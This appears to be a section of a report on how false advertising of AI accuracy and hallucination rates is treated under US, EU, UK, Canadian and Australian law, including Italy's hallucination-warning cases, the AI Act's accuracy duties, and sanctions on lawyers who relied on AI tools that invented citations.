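A company harmed by a rival's false advertising can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. It must show that the rival made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it harmed the company's sales or reputation. Customers cannot sue under this law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexmark v. Static Control* in 2014.

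The burden of proof is the main difference from an FTC or NAD case. The FTC can win by showing that the seller had no evidence, whereas a competitor normally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. If the seller of the $10 prompt layer advertises "cuts hallucinations by 80%", a rival would have to test the product and show that the true reduction is smaller. At least one federal appeals court has treated a completely unsupported claim as false, but that rule might not apply to a seller with even a poor test.

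A competitor can challenge an advertisement more easily if it mentions tests. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that the oil flowed faster, but not that it reduced engine wear, because oil left over from the last journey protected engines until the new oil reached them. Castrol won an order stopping the advertisements and did not have to prove that its own oil was better. An AI seller would be similarly vulnerable if it advertised "tests prove fewer false answers" when the tests measured only whether answers matched the supplied documents.

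When a competitor sues, a court can order the seller to stop making the claim and can award the competitor its losses or the seller's profits. The lawsuit also gives the competitor access to the seller's internal test results, which ordinary buyers almost never see.

No court seems to have decided a Lanham Act case about how often a language model hallucinates, possibly because a seller who sues over a rival's "hallucination-free" claim risks a countersuit about its own advertising. Several legal publishers made similar promises in 2023. Comparative claims are the most likely to lead to a case. If Filevine advertised that its citator performed as well as those of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both publishers would have a commercial reason to test the claim and the money to do it.

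### Investors and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act if a seller describes its product falsely to potential investors, even when no customer has complained.

Of the SEC's cases, the one against Presto Automation comes closest to involving a reliability tool. Presto sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another firm owned and ran the speech-recognition technology in the first units it deployed. Presto later introduced its own version and said the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

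Private companies can face such a case too. In April 2025, the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were completing them by hand. Many sellers of reliability tools are also start-ups raising money from investors. A founder who puts "99% accurate" in a presentation to investors needs as much evidence as one who puts it on a web page, and may face more serious consequences.

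Investors can also sue, but they have to prove more than the SEC, which can rely on some provisions that cover careless statements. In the usual private suit for fraud, investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. These suits can still get past the early stages. In 2023, a federal court in Ohio allowed shareholders to continue part of their case against the lender Upstart over its statements about its AI lending model.

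### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can start it | What has to be proved | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| State consumer law | The attorney general; in many cases customers too | The seller made a false or misleading claim | Court orders, penalties and refunds; only disclosure in the Pieces case |
| NAD | NAD, a competitor or a member of the public | The advertiser must show a reasonable basis | A recommendation to change or drop the claim |
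| Lanham Act | A business that the claim has harmed | The claim is false or misleading and matters to buyers | A court order, plus damages or the seller's profits |
| SEC | The SEC | The seller misled investors on something important; carelessness can be enough | Penalties, repayment of gains, bans for executives |
| Investor lawsuit | People who bought or sold the shares | A knowing or reckless falsehood that caused a loss | Damages |

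NAD is probably the most practical route for challenging an unsupported percentage on a small seller's website. A competitor can complain without testing the product and for much less than a lawsuit would cost, although the seller may ignore the result. The Lanham Act is better suited to disputes between large companies, where a lost contract may be worth more than the lawyers' fees. The securities laws protect investors and do little for a hospital or law firm that bought the tool.

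A subscriber who has lost $10 a month has little reason to sue alone. A class action can solve that problem by covering many customers in one case, and Kelley Drye expects more of them over AI advertising. An exact accuracy figure could help the customers' lawyers, because the page showed every visitor the same number. They would still have to show that the figure was misleading, and the seller would probably argue that many customers never read it or bought the tool for some other reason.

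## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries treat such claims?

Most consumer laws outside the United States prohibit misleading claims but do not expressly require a seller to have evidence before advertising. A regulator can demand the evidence later and, in the EU and the UK, treat the claim as false if the seller has none. Canada's law and the UK advertising industry's own code are stricter. Few regulators in these places have dealt with AI accuracy, and the most relevant cases come from Italy.

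Suppose the seller of the $10 prompt layer, still advertising an untested 80% cut in hallucinations, gains subscribers in Rome, London, Toronto and Sydney. Having no office in those cities may not protect it. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek, an AI developer with no premises outside China.

### Two EU directives

The EU regulates advertising mostly through directives, which each member country must write into its own law. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets the rules on selling to consumers. A claim is misleading if it is false, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer even though factually correct. In either case, it must also be likely to affect a decision, such as whether to buy. The directive covers claims about the results a buyer can expect and about "the results and material features of tests". Sellers can also mislead by leaving out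 information that buyers need, such as the extra refusals that the prompt causes.

EU law considers how an advertisement would affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and judges decide for themselves how such a person would read it. The FTC considers whether the advertisement would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. An advertisement that misleads one reader in six might therefore be unlawful in the United States and lawful in the EU. EU law also tolerates exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally, much as US law tolerates puffery.

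The EU leaves the burden of proof to national law, but every member country must let its courts or regulators demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the seller provides too little. They can do this without proof that the seller was careless or that anyone lost money.

The directive does not say when the seller must have the evidence. A seller that tested nothing could therefore support its claim with results that a university produced later. The advertisement would still break the US reasonable-basis rule, but it would probably be lawful in the EU unless it also implied that the seller had already run a test.

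A lawyer who buys the same prompt for her practice is acting for professional purposes, so she is not a consumer. The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC concerning misleading and comparative advertising* (2006) covers business buyers like her. It prohibits advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to affect their economic behaviour. Courts and regulators have the same power to demand evidence. Member countries must be able to stop a misleading advertisement, but the directive does not require fines. Countries can also give businesses more protection than the directive requires. Italy, for example, extends its consumer rules on unfair practices to very small firms.

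The rules for comparisons with a competitor are stricter and the same in every member country. A seller may compare only features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative", and if challenged it must produce its evidence quickly. To advertise a checker as making "fewer false citations than ChatGPT", a seller would need a test that others could verify, with questions that represent normal use. A private test with secret questions might not be enough. The vaguer claim "fewer errors than general-purpose chatbots" could also count as a comparison, because the directive covers advertisements that identify a competitor by implication.

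### Italy's cases about hallucination warnings

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 and announced it that June. In its decision, AGCM (2025) defined hallucinations as outputs containing inaccurate, misleading or invented information, and complained that DeepSeek had not told users enough about them. The complaint did not concern a promise of accuracy. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, and the company had run no advertising campaigns in Italy.

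DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already reducing them with better training data and retrieval. It also argued that it had warned its users. A line under the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar line appeared in answers about medicine, law or finance. Both were in English, even when a user asked a question in Italian.

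The company offered four commitments:

- a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box and on the sign-up page, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies;
- another notice inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- a full Italian translation of its terms of use, including the part about hallucinations;
- technical work to reduce hallucinations.

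AGCM accepted these commitments on 16 December 2025, made them binding and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out, and they have no end date. If it breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported the outcome on 5 January.

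AGCM thought the new notices would work because they were in the user's language, always visible and more direct than "for reference only". This is consistent with the FTC's view that a disclaimer seldom cures a misleading headline, because DeepSeek had no such headline. If a seller promised "hallucination-free" answers, the same notice would contradict the advertisement.

The fourth commitment is the most ambitious and the hardest to enforce. DeepSeek agreed to filter its training data, train its models specifically to reduce hallucinations and favour authoritative sources. AGCM's decision gives no starting error rate, target or test, so it would be difficult to show that DeepSeek had broken this commitment. AGCM did not rely on it, because it considered the notices enough to address its complaint.

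Italy's regulators also disagreed about which of them was responsible for the case. The communications regulator, AGCom, declined to give AGCM an opinion, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. AGCM's staff then typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek generated a conversational reply. AGCM concluded that the chatbot was not simply a search engine, and added that consumer law would apply even if a sector's own rules did too, unless the two were incompatible. The second point matters for grounding services because they do perform searches.

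Two more cases followed, and AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes how all three ended. One concerned the French developer Mistral, and the other concerned ScaleUp's NOVA AI, an app that gives users access to several chatbots. Both companies agreed to clearer warnings, and AGCM again closed the cases without finding an infringement.

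NOVA AI is the closest of the three to a reliability tool, because it is a third party's product built on other companies' models. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, AGCM noted that the app had no warnings about hallucinations, although the underlying platforms warned their own users. AGCM did not explain the significance of this difference, but it still pursued ScaleUp, which suggests that a seller cannot rely on warnings its customers might have read elsewhere.

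ScaleUp also agreed to make clear that NOVA AI only provides access to the chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. A buyer could easily have assumed that an app with several models compares their answers and picks the best one. A seller of reliability tools can create the same false impression with a phrase such as "powered by five leading models", even without giving an accuracy figure.

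BDK Advokati also reports that AGCM opened the cases against DeepSeek and ScaleUp because it considered information about hallucinations essential for choosing between AI products. AGCM reasoned that without this information, people may think they can rely fully on the answers. No court has tested this reasoning, since all three companies settled. It would apply more strongly to a tool that people buy specifically to get reliable answers.

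### What the AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, urges providers to communicate this information clearly and without misleading statements.

The Act does not set a minimum score. Someone still has to choose the measure, the test cases and the result that counts as good enough, and so far the law only requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks. A seller could try to declare the measure that makes its checker look best. But the declaration must use "relevant" measures, so a regulator could object to one that gives a high score to a checker that approves nothing.

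These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the EU adopted one in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member countries. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

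Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A reliability tool could lose its exemption if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

Even after 2027, many reliability tools will fall outside these rules, because a system is high-risk if it has a sensitive purpose, whatever its seller promises. The listed uses include analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications. Neither a browser plugin that checks a chatbot's general answers nor a customer-support chatbot for an online shop is on the list. A prompt layer sold as text may not be an AI system at all.

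Whether the list covers a legal research tool can depend on who is meant to use it. The list includes systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, but has no equivalent entry for lawyers. A publisher could therefore have to declare its product's accuracy when it sells to courts, but not when it sells the same product to law firms. A bank's checker could be covered if it helps decide whether a person gets a loan. Some systems that do only a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished are exempt, which might include a tool that checks the citations in a judge's draft.

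In medicine, a tool is generally high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale. A tool that only drafts notes often does not meet these conditions. The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is another basis for classifying a system as high-risk. The amended definition excludes systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience.

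Breaking these duties will carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The declaration may be more useful to buyers than the fines, because they can question a seller who declares 91% accuracy in the instructions but advertises 99%.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the EU's consumer rules after Brexit and then replaced them with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. According to Hill Dickinson's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025), the main consumer provisions took effect on 6 April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now impose penalties without going to court. Slaughter and May's *DMCC Act seeks to make consumer protection fit for the digital age* (2024) notes that the fines depend on turnover. The maximum is 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000,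 whichever is higher.

The CMA does not need to prove from the start that an accuracy figure is wrong. It first sends the company a provisional notice. If the company disputes the notice, the CMA can demand evidence for any factual claim under a section headed *Substantiation of claims*. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, it can decide that the claim is inaccurate. As in the EU, this power does not require the evidence to predate the advertisement. The CMA does not appear to have used it against a claim about AI accuracy.

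Business customers have separate protection under *The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008* (2008). The test is almost the same as in the EU's business directive, but misleading other traders is a criminal offence in the UK, according to Kangs Solicitors' *False Advertising and Misleading Ads in Competing Businesses* (2026). The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

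A criminal case is harder to win because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the advertisement was misleading. For a claim such as "cuts hallucinations by 80%", they would probably have to test the tool. The seller also has a defence if it relied on information from someone else and took all reasonable precautions. A seller that repeated a developer's benchmark score might try this defence, but it would have trouble explaining why it never tested its own product.

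The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK advertising industry's own regulator, comes closest to the US approach. Bird & Bird's *AI and advertising* cites rule 3.7 of the ASA's code, which requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for their claims before publishing them. The code also covers companies' own websites and advertisements aimed at businesses, so an untested "99% accurate" claim on a legal publisher's website would break it.

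The ASA's *AI as a marketing term* tells marketers to hold evidence for claims about an AI product's performance and for claims that it outperforms a product without AI. Marketers "cannot just blame a third-party developer" if the product fails, which closely matches the FTC's warning. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* gives the example of an app that estimates the nutrients in a meal from a photo. An advertisement for the app could be misleading without evidence of its accuracy, and could also be irresponsible if users ended up eating badly. The same guidance accepts obvious exaggeration, as when the ASA let a car insurer say that its policy "really solves your problems".

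The ASA judges only the advertisement, not the answers the AI product gives. It seems to have made no ruling on a hallucination rate or on a tool for making chatbots more truthful. It has upheld a complaint about an advertisement for an AI product because the advertisement made unauthorised medical claims and discouraged essential treatment.

In June 2026 the ASA also ruled against Novabeyond, the maker of a phone app. According to Gordons' *ASA ruling on phone application* (2026), the advertisements misleadingly implied that the app could monitor blood pressure. One showed a person pressing a finger against a screen marked "BLOOD PRESSURE". ASA's *Novabeyond Ltd* (2026) explains that the regulator's own AI monitoring system had picked out the advertisement. The claim was about what software could do, not how often an AI is right, but the case shows that the ASA can find a small seller without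 waiting for a complaint.

The ASA publishes its rulings and tells advertisers to withdraw or change the claim. It cannot fine anyone, but if an advertiser refuses, it can refer them to the authorities.

### Canada and Australia

Under Canada's Competition Act, a company may not make a claim to the public about a product's performance unless the claim is based on an "adequate and proper test" done beforehand. The company has to prove that the test was done.

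In 2010 the Canadian mobile carrier Rogers advertised that customers of its Chatr brand would have fewer dropped calls than customers of new rival networks. An Ontario court found in 2013 that the claim was not false, but that Rogers had not properly tested it in some cities before advertising. The court later ordered a penalty of C$500,000. A seller of a reliability tool could also lose a case for advertising an accuracy figure without proper testing, even if later tests showed that the figure was right.

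The Act does not define "adequate and proper", so courts decide what is enough by looking at the claim and the product. But the Act requires a test of the product being sold, so a benchmark score from a different product would be weak support here too. Canada's Competition Bureau does not appear to have used the rule against a claim about AI accuracy yet.

In Australia, consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in trade and false claims about a product's performance or benefits. The regulator, the ACCC, normally has to prove in court that the claim was misleading. It can first send a "substantiation notice", which gives the seller 21 days to provide evidence for the claim. Ignoring the notice is illegal, but a seller does not automatically lose the case by replying with poor evidence.

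Sellers have a heavier burden when they make predictions. A claim about the future counts as misleading if the seller had no reasonable grounds for it, and a court will assume there were none unless the seller produces some evidence of them. If the prompt seller had run tests, it would therefore be a little safer writing "cut hallucinations by 80% in our tests" than "will cut your hallucinations by 80%".

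Australia seems to have had no public case about how often an AI tool is right. The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025 over subscriptions that included its Copilot assistant, but the dispute was about prices and whether customers knew they could keep a cheaper plan.

An older Australian case about the hotel website Trivago is a better guide. Trivago advertised that it would help people find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm ranked offers partly by how much booking sites paid it. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. The Federal Court ordered a penalty of A$44.7 million in 2022. A prompt layer that promises truthful answers while favouring a publisher that pays the seller would raise much the same problem. The case also shows how demanding the burden of proof can be for a regulator, since the ACCC needed expert evidence on how the algorithm worked.

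### How the regimes compare

| Law or code | Who has to prove the claim? | Does it protect business buyers? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | National law decides; the regulator can demand evidence | No, though countries may extend it | Set nationally; in coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| EU business directive | The same | Yes | Orders to stop; fines are up to each country |
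| UK 2024 Act | The CMA can demand evidence | No | Up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK business regulations | The prosecutor, in a criminal case | Yes | A fine or up to two years in prison |
| UK advertising code | The seller, before publication | Yes | Publicity and withdrawal of the claim; no fine |
| Canada | The seller, which must have tested first | Generally, if the claim is made to the public | For a company, up to C$10 million or three times its gain, whichever is higher, and more for repeat offences |
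| Australia | Usually the regulator or the person suing | Yes | Can exceed A$50 million for a company |

The prompt seller's untested 80% claim would be easiest to challenge in Canada or before the ASA, where the lack of a test is enough. It would be hardest in Australia, where the ACCC might have to run the 500 questions itself. The EU and the CMA fall in between, because a seller there can try to gather evidence after the regulator asks for it. This helps a seller whose product works, but if the product doesn't work, it only delays the consequences while customers keep paying on the basis of a made-up figure.

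Australia probably offers the most protection to a law firm that has bought a research tool. The firm can sue for its losses under the general ban on misleading conduct, without showing that the seller was dishonest. Since June 2025, Canada has let private parties ask its Competition Tribunal to hear deceptive-marketing cases, though they need permission first. In the EU, the consumer directive gives consumers a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. The business directive gives law firms no such right, so they have to rely on national law and their contracts.

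For a small seller, the maximum penalty varies widely by jurisdiction. If the prompt layer had 1,000 subscribers, all in the EU, it would earn $120,000 a year, and a maximum fine of 4% would be $4,800, though a member country could set a higher maximum, as Italy does. The maximum for the same seller would be £300,000 in the UK and C$10 million in Canada, although a court would be unlikely to impose anything close to that on such a small business. None of the companies in the three Italian cases about hallucinations was fined.

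## What risks do institutions run, and what can they ask for?

An institution that relies on a seller's accuracy claim usually bears the consequences of any errors itself. It still owes its duties to courts, patients or the public, and the purchase contract often limits what it can recover from the seller. Its best protection is to test the tool before buying it and keep checking its output afterwards.

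### How a promise turns into an error

Suppose a law firm uses a general chatbot that gets ten citations in 100 wrong, and its staff catch eight of the ten. The firm then buys a research tool that gets only four in 100 wrong. Reassured by the seller, the staff check less and catch only one of the four. The firm now files three wrong citations per 100 instead of two, even though the tool makes fewer errors than the chatbot. The firm would file fewer wrong citations than before only if its staff caught more than half of the tool's errors.

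Some evidence suggests that trust reduces checking. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show that trust caused people to think less critically.

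*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that bad advice affects users' judgement. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and none had to follow the advice. The study was small, and few commercial products would be wrong in half of all cases, but such frequent errors should also have made the doctors more suspicious.

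Links to sources may help users avoid relying on wrong answers. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation made users rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. When the answers came with sources, users relied less on the wrong ones. This supports sellers of legal tools who advertise linked citations, as long as lawyers open the links.

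None of these studies tested whether an advertisement makes people check less. The evidence that it does comes mainly from lawyers who were explaining themselves to judges and had an obvious reason to blame someone else.

Errors can also get past several people when each trusts the one before. The District of Kansas described how a lawyer in a case against Overstock received two draft filings on the day they were due. He read both in full, but no quotation or citation stood out to him, so he relied on the colleagues he understood had written the drafts to make sure they were accurate. The drafts contained AI-generated errors that nobody had checked for.

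A firm can place the same trust in its own system. AEI's *Generative AI and Fabricated Judicial Opinions* describes a filing by the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan that cited non-existent cases. The lawyers explained that "our internal artificial intelligence platform" had hallucinated them.

### Lawyers who relied on a seller

The clearest case of reliance on an advertisement involves LexisNexis. Charlotin recounts on LLRX that a lawyer quoted the company's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations to the court, and wrote that they had relied on the product because of its reputation and "its explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar.

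Another lawyer wrote that horror stories about invented cases had made them hesitant to use AI. Eve's staff then gave several presentations at the firm and assured the lawyer in training sessions that safeguards would "minimize hallucinations". That promise is weaker than LexisNexis's and may have been true, but the lawyer still needed to check the tool's output, because a tool that makes few errors can still put one in a brief.

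Charlotin also mentions an Australian lawyer who used ChatGPT and a smaller product called CourtAid. In a 2023 blog post that is still online, CourtAid claimed to stand out by "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination". It isn't clear whether the lawyer had read the post or which product made the errors.

*Dodge v. FirstService* (District of Arizona, 2025) involved the product closest to a prompt layer. According to a summary in *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), the lawyer had used "Federally Lawyer", an add-on to ChatGPT, for research and drafting and had not checked its citations. The brief misquoted cases, misstated what courts had decided and cited a case that did not exist. The judge considered "the public humiliation" enough and imposed no further sanction, because the lawyer had admitted the mistake and reported himself to the bar, and the errors had not harmed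 his client.

Some attempts to blame a product fail for lack of evidence. Spill's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes a decision about a lawyer who blamed LexisNexis's "AI-driven features" but could not tell the court which ones she had used or how they had produced the false citations. In a Connecticut case, a lawyer said he had used the legal research site Descrybe.ai to draft a filing, but the company disputes that its product can draft documents, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*.

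A firm that keeps no record of what its staff typed and what the tool answered cannot settle such a dispute, and it would have the same difficulty if it tried to recover money from the seller.

### What Charlotin's database shows

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count all false citations or all uses of AI. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

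Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Most of them (885) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The median amount was $3,000 among lawyers' entries that included a sum of money, so the $3,500 fine was fairly typical.

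The database contains little information about reliability tools. Vaquill found a named product in only 117 of the 587 lawyers' entries. About 57 of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. The products sold to lawyers therefore appear in about 5–7% of all the lawyers' entries, but this is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each product. The entries do show that a firm can't solve the problem by banning ChatGPT and buying a legal tool.

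The quarterly totals have begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace that would bring the quarter to about 200, though he may still find more. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His view is somewhat more credible because he has developed a citation checker, which would be easier to sell if the problem were growing.

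The number of errors may be falling more slowly than the number of cases in which courts catch them. Courts will miss more errors if tools now invent fewer precedents but misdescribe more real ones, because misdescriptions are harder to spot.

### Why a seller's promise is no excuse

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The lawyer who quoted LexisNexis could argue that relying on a respected publisher's promise was a reasonable inquiry. The argument has some appeal because lawyers have relied on publishers' editors and citators for generations.

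Judges have rejected this defense because a lawyer can check a citation by opening the case. In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Lee v. R&R Home Care*, the judge wrote that lawyers must, at the very least, read the authorities they rely on. The test is objective, so good intentions don't satisfy it. The lawyer had used Google's Gemini, admitted it promptly and taken a course on AI. The judge took this into account when setting the penalty, but still fined him $1,000 and barred his firm from paying it.

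In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a judge in the Northern District of California described the duty to check every filing as "nondelegable to other attorneys or to technology". Rule 11 did not apply because it exempts disputes about the exchange of evidence, so the judge relied on the court's local rules and its general power to discipline lawyers. He sanctioned a senior lawyer who was named on the filing but had not signed it, for failing to supervise the colleague who had.

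The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) deals most directly with specialised products. A lawyer's employee uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of a brief, and the lawyer then spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious partly because the filed brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They wrote that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford study.

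The court in *Farris* removed the lawyer from the case and referred him for possible discipline, and he received no pay for the appeal. His client, who was appealing a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The client did not choose the tool and had no chance to check it, which is a good reason to leave the duty with the lawyer.

Judges have become less patient as the risk has become better known. The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". Blaming a tool without fixing the errors can be far more expensive. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers said that inaccurate citations had come from an automated citation tool. The judge later found that they had deleted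 fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them, and called this a cover-up. Sanctions in the case totaled $110,204, the largest figure Vaquill found for any American case involving a lawyer.

A firm's precautions may protect it from punishment even when they don't prevent an error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee still filed quotations that did not exist. When told about them, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not punish the firm, seemingly because of its policy.

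Testing a tool can also justify checking its output less in some kinds of work. The American Bar Association advises in Formal Opinion 512 that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has found a tool dependable may need to check less when using it to generate ideas. Someone still needs to open any case cited in a court filing.

Courts occasionally examine the conduct of the people who sold the service. In *Gardner v. Nationstar Mortgage*, a widow trying to stop a foreclosure had paid document preparers who secretly used AI to draft her filings. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge sent the order to Arizona's state bar and attorney general for possible investigation. The judge was concerned that the preparers seemed to be posing as lawyers and taking money the widow could have put towards her mortgage, not that they had advertised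 a false accuracy rate.

### Government, education and medicine

Public bodies face similar risks, though few of the known cases involve a seller's promise. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. This was more a misuse of the tool than misplaced trust in its accuracy.

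A case involving the Crown Prosecution Service is closer to over-reliance. A senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent in the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage saying the Guardian understood that the precedent had come from an AI answer to an internet search. An institution can therefore be exposed to AI errors without buying any AI product, because its staff will see AI answers in ordinary search results.

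Customers can hold an institution to what its chatbot tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, reasoning that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. A bank whose chatbot misstates its loan conditions could expect a similar ruling, even if it had paid for a checker meant to catch such mistakes.

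Universities have relied on AI-text detectors, the kind of product Workado sold. In October 2025, Australia's ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of the referrals after investigation, but students who had done nothing wrong still had to defend themselves. In March 2025, it stopped using the AI detector made by Turnitin, a software company that had warned universities not to treat a score as proof.

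In medicine, the Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI's recommendations. No court seems to have decided who pays when a patient is harmed by a severe error in an AI-written summary and the seller had advertised such errors as very rare. The hospitals that used Pieces Technologies' software could face that question, but Texas did not allege that any patient had been harmed. Doctors are also in a harder position than lawyers, because checking a patient summary properly can mean reading the whole record, which is the work the hospital bought the software to avoid.

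### What the contract takes back

A seller's contract often protects the buyer much less than the advertising suggests. Suppose a law firm pays $24,000 a year for a research tool after a salesperson writes in an email that it is "99% accurate". The tool gets a filing deadline wrong, the firm doesn't notice, and its client loses a claim worth $500,000. The client sues the firm for negligence, and the firm seeks compensation from the seller.

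Three common contract clauses can block or limit recovery of the loss. An accuracy disclaimer provides the tool "as is" and makes clear that users should verify its output. A liability cap limits any claim, often to the fees for the previous twelve months. Here that would be $24,000, less than 5% of the loss. An entire-agreement clause makes the signed document the whole agreement and is meant to exclude earlier emails, presentations and web pages.

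*Warranty law* could help the firm if these clauses don't block its claim. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a factual statement about a product can become an express warranty without the word "guarantee" if it is part of the basis of the bargain. If the contract itself promises 99% accuracy, a general disclaimer elsewhere usually can't cancel that promise. But if the figure appears only in the email, a court will often treat the signed contract as complete and disregard the email. Courts also disagree about whether the Code covers software used over the internet, so the firm may have to rely on ordinary contract law.

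*Misrepresentation law* deals with false statements that led someone to sign. In many US states, a general entire-agreement clause does not block a fraud claim. A clause in which the buyer specifically agrees that it did not rely on statements about accuracy is more likely to block one, and courts in New York and Delaware often enforce such clauses between businesses. The firm would also have to show that the seller knew the figure was false or was reckless about it, and that the firm was justified in relying on it. Justified reliance is difficult to show for a lawyer whose contract required her to verify everything.

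A seller that says it has tested its tool's accuracy when it hasn't could be liable for fraud, and a liability cap in its contract might not protect it. In an English case, the broadcaster BSkyB hired the technology company EDS to build a customer-service system. EDS had said that it had properly analysed how long the job would take, but it had not. In 2010, the High Court found this claim fraudulent, so the contract's £30 million liability cap did not apply, and EDS's owner paid £318 million to settle. A seller that honestly repeats the results of a poor test is much safer.

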